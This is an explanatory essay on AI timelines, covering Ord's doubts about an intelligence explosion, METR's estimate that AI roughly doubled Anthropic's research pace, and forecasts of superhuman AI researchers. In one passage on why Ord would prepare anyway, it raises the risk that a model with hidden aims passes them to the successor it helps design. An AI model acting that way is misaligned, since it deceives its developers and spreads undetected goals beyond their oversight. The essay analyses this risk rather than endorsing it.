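The philosopher Toby Ord thinks having new ideas may be the hardest task to automate. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord contrasts two pictures of self-improvement. In the older one, which Yudkowsky developed, a single program repeatedly rewrites its own source code and reaches superintelligence before anyone can intervene. In the newer one, thousands of researchers work alongside AI systems, as they do today, and the systems take over coding and simple experiments first.

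Faster coding helps little if something else is holding research back. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, notice which conceptual problems matter, and invent new designs for AI systems. Ord thinks current AI has not shown these abilities. He distinguishes "hill climbing", making many small improvements towards a measurable goal, from rare ideas such as connectionism, building intelligence from networks of simple units. Current methods might drive their own improvement if hill climbing is enough, but if the field needs more ideas like connectionism, AI may speed up every part of research except the most important one, coming up with those ideas.

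Ord's other reason is that problems may grow harder as fast as the researchers improve, or the technology may approach fundamental limits. Progress would then level off after a burst of speed, even if AI had the full range of human research skills. This is the case where r is below 1, and the historical data are too uncertain to rule it out.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the most direct reply to the argument about ideas. He argues that AI research has many goals that a computer can check. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Methods found while pursuing one narrow goal often work elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine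 translation, and companies now also use it to generate images.

Patel also answers an objection from Cindy Wu, a reader who thinks that choosing the goal is most of the work. A model can learn to score well on a measure without gaining the ability it stands for, so someone has to turn a vague idea of intelligence into a test that models can't cheat. Patel replies that predicting unseen text has served as such a test for years. But his transformer example only partly answers Ord. It shows that hill climbing can lead to a general idea, but in that case people came up with the idea.

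The mathematical results of 2026 leave the same gap. Shortly before Ord spoke, AI had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. Ord found this impressive but noted that mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and create new branches of their subject. People also posed the Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in the autumn. Patel would answer that AI research contains plenty of easy gains for an extremely persistent system that can connect ideas from neighbouring fields, as AI did in mathematics.

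Ord thinks an intelligence explosion probably won't happen. It could also come late, if people have to supply the missing ideas at their usual pace before AI can take over. His doubts would be much harder to maintain if an AI system chose its own direction of research and developed a new architecture or training method that rival companies then adopted. A company announcing that AI wrote all its code would not weaken his doubts, since he already expects AI to automate coding.

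### Why Ord would prepare anyway

Ord still finds an explosion credible, and he thinks even a temporary acceleration would be dangerous. AI might speed up programming and capability research more than safety research or lawmaking, so that companies reach each level of capability less prepared. A model with hidden aims could also pass them on when it helps design its successor, so one undetected failure could affect every later model.

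People usually learn to control a technology from accidents with weaker versions, as they did with cars. If companies fit five years of progress into one, they might skip the weaker AI systems whose failures would have led to new rules. A sharp acceleration also gives each company more reason to hurry. A company that is a year behind stays about a year behind when progress is steady, but it could fall many years' worth of progress behind if the leader accelerates first.

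None of these dangers requires r to stay above 1. Ord therefore wants governments to guard against powerful AI arriving early, and also to build treaties and institutions that take many years to set up. He thinks uncertainty about the date doesn't justify planning around whichever date is most convenient.

### From AI research to every other field

The arguments so far concern whether AI can speed up AI research. Superintelligence also has to be better than people at law, management, medicine and everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that we can learn little about this broader ability from evidence about AI research. METR's report on Anthropic measures progress towards a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), but the AI Futures Project used it to forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which must match top experts at virtually all cognitive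 tasks. The project models the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research, an assumption that people who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually dispute.

They argue that AI researchers, however good, would need data from outside their own field. Tadepalli finds it "generally plausible" that work without clear measures of success delays this step, but he hasn't studied the question enough to take a side. He claims more firmly that anyone who, before METR's report, expected progress to stall between SAR and TED-AI should still expect it to.

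AI could be slow to learn jobs that give slow feedback. Models became very good at mathematics and coding by attempting problems thousands of times while a computer checked the answers. Ord points out that an AI learning this way to run a café profitably would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. It would also have to wait for results. If a skill takes ten rounds of trial and correction, and each round needs three months of results from a real business, learning it takes two and a half years, however fast the AI is. Companies can run many trials at once, but each round has to wait for the results of the previous one.

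Ord compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who lacks experience, contacts and other people's trust. He estimates that it might need six months to 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job. Copies could pool what they learn, but they would still have to wait for events such as recessions to happen before they could learn from experiencing them.

AI companies may also be widening the gap by focusing on their own field. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, observes that the industry once sought general intelligence and now concentrates on coding and AI research. Reed questions the common inference that superintelligence in every field would follow shortly after AI research is automated. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. A company that judges its models mainly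 by how well they build other models could improve them very quickly on that measure and much less on everything else.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the strongest versions of this argument, including the claim that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that missing data would slow an intelligence explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating. One reason is that people learn jobs from far fewer examples than AI does, so better learning methods must be possible. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Davidson expects AI to match this "sample efficiency" quickly, though it will probably take new approaches. This reply depends on the answer to Ord's question about ideas. If AI researchers can only make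 incremental improvements, they may not find a new way of learning, and the shortage of data will last longer.

Patel offers some evidence that outside expertise matters less than it seems. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the text collections and model designs that researchers used between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers learned to filter text and generate artificial text, which requires no expertise in other subjects. However, filtering only helps when a useful record exists, and much of what an experienced manager or surgeon knows has never been written down.

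A shortage of outside data would make takeoff longer. AI research could still accelerate as fast as the AI Futures Project expects, but the delay would come between SAR and TED-AI. How much this would delay superintelligence depends partly on how the term is defined. An AI that far surpassed people at science, programming and persuasion but ran companies badly would not count as superintelligence under the definition used here, though it could already be extremely dangerous.

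This argument would be weaker if new models improved as quickly in fields with little data and slow feedback as they do in coding. The evidence against it would be even clearer if a model learned an unfamiliar job to a professional standard from about as many examples as a human trainee needs. If models reach SAR within two years and still need a large new data set for every profession, the people who expect long timelines will look right.

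### The time it takes to retrain

Finally, retraining limits how short some rounds of improvement can be. A new architecture, for example, only helps after the company trains a new model from scratch, which takes months. AI researchers might find ten such improvements in a week, but the old model has to keep doing the research until the next training run ends.

Suppose a training run takes four months and a company starts each run as soon as the last one finishes. Ten generations of models then take 40 months. But the company could use part of each gain in efficiency to make the next run shorter. If every run is a fifth shorter than the one before, the ten runs take just under 18 months. To do the same amount of training in a run that is a fifth shorter, the company needs algorithms that are 25% more efficient, and it can't also use that gain to make the model more capable.

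The company can also improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. It can train the model further, or improve the software that lets it use tools and divide up work. Such changes can take days or weeks. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, considered the delay from retraining and concluded that workarounds could still allow a runaway feedback loop. How well these workarounds would work depends on how much a company can improve an old model before it needs a new architecture, which may change from one generation to the next.

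Retraining therefore lengthens an explosion but doesn't prevent it. Retraining alone probably adds months or a few years, because a company under pressure has strong reasons to shorten its training runs. The delay would matter much less if, by 2028, companies were training large models from scratch every few weeks and each was clearly better than the last. Frequent releases would not be enough to show this, since a company can release several versions of a model it trained only once.

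## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Outsiders have mostly had to judge how much AI helps AI research from public models and what companies choose to publish. In autumn 2026, METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR guessed that AI was the main reason.

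### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on its assessment of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The records covered unreleased models, which METR didn't try itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

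Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

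The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

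METR also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that progress on "well-specified tasks" had roughly doubled in speed. These tasks have clear goals, and a program or another model can grade them. The team would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding data on the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The later internal models make it harder to believe that Anthropic made one large jump in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise improved at its old pace. A sceptic could still argue this from the public models alone.

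METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, if Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it would have moved at about 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thought other factors probably played a larger role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

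People still led the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

The 80% figure is the judgement of a small team with unusually good access. Readers can't check it, and they have much less evidence for it than for the 1.9 figure. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It told METR that this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on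 this.

### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, uses a doubling as the threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

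In April 2026, Anthropic said it was "well short of" a sustained doubling of research speed due to AI. In August, it said in its public risk report that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and concluded that the public report understated the speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

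By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. The answer could depend on the baseline. Anthropic's rule compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, while METR's figure of 1.9 compares it with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic.

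### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because researchers are only one of the inputs. Cotra estimates the labour uplift (how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it) in three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from chips. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. To double the total,

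required speed-up in algorithmic progress = 1 + 1/s.

If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, researchers now have to improve them 3 times as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, the figure is 2.5. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. (Anthropic calls these algorithmic gains "compute multipliers", since each one has the same effect as a larger training run.)

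The second step allows for experiments, which also need computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½.

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes 4 times the labour (2²), and tripling it takes 9 times (3²). The labour uplift must therefore be about 4 to 9 times.

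The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose a company used to have to double its research effort every year to keep up a steady pace. At 2.5 times that pace, it uses up the easy ideas 2.5 times as fast and needs to double its effort about every five months. The company is still hiring at the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the uplift may need to be around 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

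Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside, so that people read, think, talk and write code ten times faster. This is a bigger gain than giving each researcher nine more colleagues, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, uses a similar definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A company has a fourfold uplift if its AI is as useful to it as having no AI but staff who could each do four hours of work in an hour. In April, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold uplift.

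### What researchers report

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions to report how much the company's best internal model sped up their work, and the average was about 12 times. Cotra finds that this fits the calculation surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People tend to remember the tasks on which AI saved them a week, and may forget the time spent in meetings and waiting for results.

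Other evidence suggests a smaller uplift. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the uplift from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the standard formula gives an uplift of 8^½, or about 2.8.

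Kwa found that this result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved much of their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster to produce eight times the code, and the overall uplift is 2.75. If it is a good substitute, they would have spent more time coding, so a speed-up of about 5 times is enough, and the overall uplift is 2.91. More verbose or barely useful code would lower the uplift, and Kwa settled on about 2.5.

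METR (2026) also surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who thought AI made them about 3 times faster but raised the value of their work by less than that. The table compares these figures with the others.

| Source | What the figure measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | How much faster staff do their own work | 12 |
| Cotra | Labour uplift needed to keep overall progress at twice its old pace | about 10 |
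| Anthropic staff survey, March 2026 | Increase in respondents' own output | 4 |
| Kwa | Labour uplift implied by code output in spring 2026 | about 2.5 |
| METR's survey, published May 2026 | Increase in the value of respondents' work | 1.4–2 |
| Tadepalli, using an OpenAI survey | Labour uplift from the newest AI compared with GPT-5.2 | about 1.3 |

Some of the spread exists because Anthropic's models improved between the spring and October. Self-reports are also unreliable. In an earlier METR experiment, open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

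Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that even a sevenfold uplift was implausible. At that level, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing the newest AI models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept such a trade. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power to keep using the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to about a 1.3-fold uplift, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

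The OpenAI figure is probably too low for a direct comparison with Cotra's. It leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and it comes from a different company. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher. Still, respondents had to consider what they would give up, which makes their answers harder to inflate than answers to a poll about speed. An uplift of 10 looks doubtful unless the respondents badly misjudged how much they depend on AI.

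### Did more computing power cause the acceleration?

Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which a company uses to build its models, but not in the computing power it uses to test ideas. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly increased its computing power for experiments. If AI lets a researcher set up ten experiments in the time one used to take, the company has a strong reason to give that researcher more chips.

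In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates the effect with a formula from Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

If AI makes researchers twice as productive and Anthropic doubles its experiment compute to match, the pace of software progress doubles. The extra labour multiplies the pace by about 1.46 and the extra compute by about 1.37. By this measure, AI accounts for 55% of the combined effect. If METR's 80% actually covers both labour and compute, AI's own share of the acceleration falls to 44%.

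This would also remove much of the conflict between METR's finding and the lower estimates of uplift. Greenblatt's formula requires a labour uplift of about 3.5 to double the pace of software progress if experiment compute stays on its old trend, but only 2 if compute rises in step with the uplift. The 2- to 3-fold speed-up in Cotra's first step would then require an uplift of 2 to 3, close to what Kwa inferred from code. If new ideas become harder to find, the required uplift would rise again, but from a much lower level.

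Tadepalli's argument is weakest on the price of computing power. Anthropic can't buy unlimited chips at a constant price, and any chips it moves to experiments are unavailable for training or customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, gives Tadepalli's answer to this objection. For AI to deserve 80% of the credit, the cost of additional computing power would have to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling. Alternatively, Anthropic would need to have made less than a third of the best possible adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a company that constantly reconsiders how to use its chips.

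METR may also have seen evidence on this in the material that Anthropic redacted. Even if Tadepalli's numbers are right, AI could still have started the acceleration, since Anthropic would have had less reason to run so many more experiments if its researchers had not become more productive. The two accounts then differ mainly on how much the acceleration should weaken when Anthropic can't get chips fast enough. It should weaken more if it depended on extra chips than if it came mostly from labour uplift.

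Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how much its experiment compute has grown since October 2025. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular figures on how the company divides its computing power and how much of its research AI does. However, METR was due to check how the company splits computing power between safety and capabilities, and Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

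### Could Anthropic have been catching up?

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic made the same change in training as OpenAI, a year later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments that began in 2024, the forum writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. OpenAI trained these models through large-scale trial and error to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, so each company has sped up about twofold once. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to AI coding assistants, because they were not good enough in 2024.

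This would fit METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together, since some of the others had already sped up during METR's baseline period. It would also fit METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. But METR thinks AI now accounts for most of the faster pace, whatever started it. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how strongly they count against the catch-up explanation.

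The index data are also consistent with a mixture of causes. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the points quite well. When they assumed that Mythos took ten weeks to affect research, the figure rose to 1.69. They suspect that the acceleration was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. Hiring may have contributed too. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, one called it the biggest factor and another said it was one of the two biggest.

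Tadepalli sees Google DeepMind's recovery as further evidence that AI does not yet play a large role in speeding up AI research. DeepMind had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but its newest public models have largely closed the gap, even though many people assumed that its rivals would use their better internal models to pull further ahead. If AI uplift mostly determined the pace of research, a company with weaker AI should have found it very difficult to catch up. Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models, but a feedback loop strong enough to lock in the leaders' advantage was not visible in public models by November.

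The case that Anthropic's progress has accelerated is stronger than the case for any particular cause. Even Tadepalli accepts that it has sped up, and expects extra computing power to matter about as much as AI, which would still make AI's effect substantial. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### AI can do longer tasks, but tests favour clear ones

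METR instead measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete by itself half the time. On METR's original graph, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, AI would go from completing a 40-hour week of work to completing a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in just under two years. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the graph in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

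A long time horizon doesn't show how much faster a company's research goes. An AI agent that completes a week's worth of programming may save a researcher that week, or it may do work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. A 50% success rate also means someone has to find and fix the failures, which is easy when a program can check the answer and much harder when it can't.

METR's new tests included some work without checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and were still weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. Choosing a new research direction also requires judgement, and companies find it hard to train models for this because success is vague and slow to confirm.

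This limits what METR's findings imply about superintelligence. The capability index and the time horizons mostly measure performance on well-specified tasks, so they can't easily show whether AI is close to replacing the people who decide what Anthropic should work on. They are even weaker evidence about whether an AI that had mastered AI research would soon surpass people in every other field.

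A doubled pace would not bring superintelligence quickly by itself. If, for illustration, superintelligence needed ten more years of progress at the old rate, it would take five years at a constant 2 times that rate and about seven at 1.4 times. Getting there in one year would require an average of ten times the old rate. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year therefore depends on the acceleration compounding, with each improvement in AI speeding up the next. METR's report led several forecasters to expect superintelligence sooner, but one year of faster progress is too short to show whether the pace will keep rising or settle at the new level.

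## When do forecasters expect superintelligence if development is not slowed?

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. In spring 2026, the median expert on a large forecasting panel had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about 2050. Although the two forecasts concern different milestones, most of the gap seems to come from disagreement about whether AI research will soon speed itself up.

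### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Model simulates research at a leading AI company, starting from projections of the company's computing power and staff. People and AI systems write code and run experiments, which makes the company's algorithms more efficient. This raises effective compute and produces more capable AI, which then does more of the research. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Some of these values come from data, but the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

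In the simulation, AI takes over coding first. To estimate when, the forecasters need to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) requires. They originally guessed the length of coding task an AC must be able to complete, then extended METR's time-horizon trend to that length. Nobody knows what length is enough, so in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other methods. One uses revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points that AI gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They prefer the other, which uses coding uplift, meaning the labour uplift for programming alone.

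A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 in August 2026, that its excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the AC in May 2028. If the uplift in August was 1.2, the top of the range that METR found in a February 2026 study, the date moves to about May 2029. If it was 2 but the doubling time is 3.5 months, as the forecasters inferred from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is November 2027.

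Next, the simulated AI improves at research taste until it matches the best human researcher, which makes it a SAR. This goes faster if the AI already has good taste when it finishes automating coding, and slower if chips for experiments are scarce.

After SAR, the speed of takeoff depends heavily on whether better taste alone can make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the December 2025 model, with Eli Lifland's median inputs, each took 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about ten months at a ratio of 0.7 and six and a half years at 1.2. The full simulation is less extreme because the company also keeps adding chips. Lifland's inputs are very uncertain, and the doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations.

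In August, the forecasters also began to simulate the time a company needs to train a model before new algorithms can help it. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in their simulations and lets them estimate how much a policy that limits computing power would slow AI down.

### The dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Kokotajlo considered that the most likely year, but his median, the date by which he gave a 50% chance, was 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the scenario is at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. The median tends to be later than the most likely year in these forecasts because forecasters may also give a substantial chance to dates decades away.

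AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists articles from early 2026 in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and elsewhere that mistakenly compared the project's old modal year with a prediction from its new model based on median inputs. Some also presented Lifland's later dates as Kokotajlo's, because the model's website showed Lifland's inputs by default. Both forecasters' medians had still moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, by which he means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035.

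Most of this change came from fixing the model rather than from new evidence about AI. With Lifland's median inputs, the date for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger version of an AC, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had not properly allowed for ideas getting harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help during that period. Slower projected growth in chips and staff added about a year, and including the computing power that experiments need added about another. Revised inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend, also added about a year.

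Three months after the new model came out, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo's median for an AC and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland's. METR's time horizons were growing faster than the two had assumed, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the task length he required of an AC from three years of human work to one.

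By August, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for an AC:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three use the same model. Their earliest dates are months apart, but their latest dates differ by 40 years because they choose different inputs and then adjust the results by judgement. For example, Halstead's simulations gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030, but he thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

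Kokotajlo was struck that the time-horizon, revenue and uplift methods all gave him nearly the same date. But he guessed the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three separate teams reaching the same answer would be. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

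### The November 2026 forecast

Using METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, a speed-up about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The biggest correction in December 2025 had been to lower the estimate of how much AI helps before it automates coding, and METR's finding suggests that this correction may have gone too far.

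The forecasters then estimated a date for SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
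| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that a software-only explosion is possible | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The estimate based on research taste is July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The estimate based on the capability index is December if Anthropic's self-reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago.

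To get the February date, the forecasters took the median of only the simulations that showed a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because most simulations that reach 1.7 by November are growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months would imply.

Some of these dates may be too late, because several of the simple methods assume that automation will not speed up progress any further. But the methods all rely heavily on Anthropic's data, and the filtered model also depends directly on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR's main estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, the model filters for an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7. Tadepalli calculated a share of 44% after allowing for extra experiment compute, which would make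 the AI-driven speed-up only about 1.4. Filtering for 1.4 would keep slower simulations and give a later date.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that these would change the main conclusions. There is reason for caution about the February date, because the filter keeps only runs to which the unfiltered model gave a very low probability, and the model may be wrong about what happens next in those runs. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why the probability was so low, but did not reach a firm answer.

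The forecasters give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. This forecast is less well supported than the one for SAR, because METR's report contains no evidence on the step from SAR to TED-AI. That lack of evidence is one reason Tadepalli thinks people are revising their forecasts too quickly.

### What other forecasters expect

Some people outside the AI Futures Project give similar dates. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, recently joined OpenAI's board, and wrote the 2018 post that gave the standard definition of a slow takeoff. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. His estimate was for AI much better than humans at almost everything, a more demanding milestone than SAR or TED-AI.

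Patel has also shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He calls this superintelligence, but it matches the definition of TED-AI. His forecast is not fully independent of the AI Futures Project's, because he cites the same METR report and worked on the essay with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

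Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a SAR in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had built something close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks many people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, and that some have now changed them too much.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10–20% chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil doubts the evidence that AI could keep accelerating research through many orders of magnitude just by using a fixed stock of chips and data more efficiently. His median for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo agreed that even Erdil's estimate is high enough to need a serious plan.

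The forecasting panel gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

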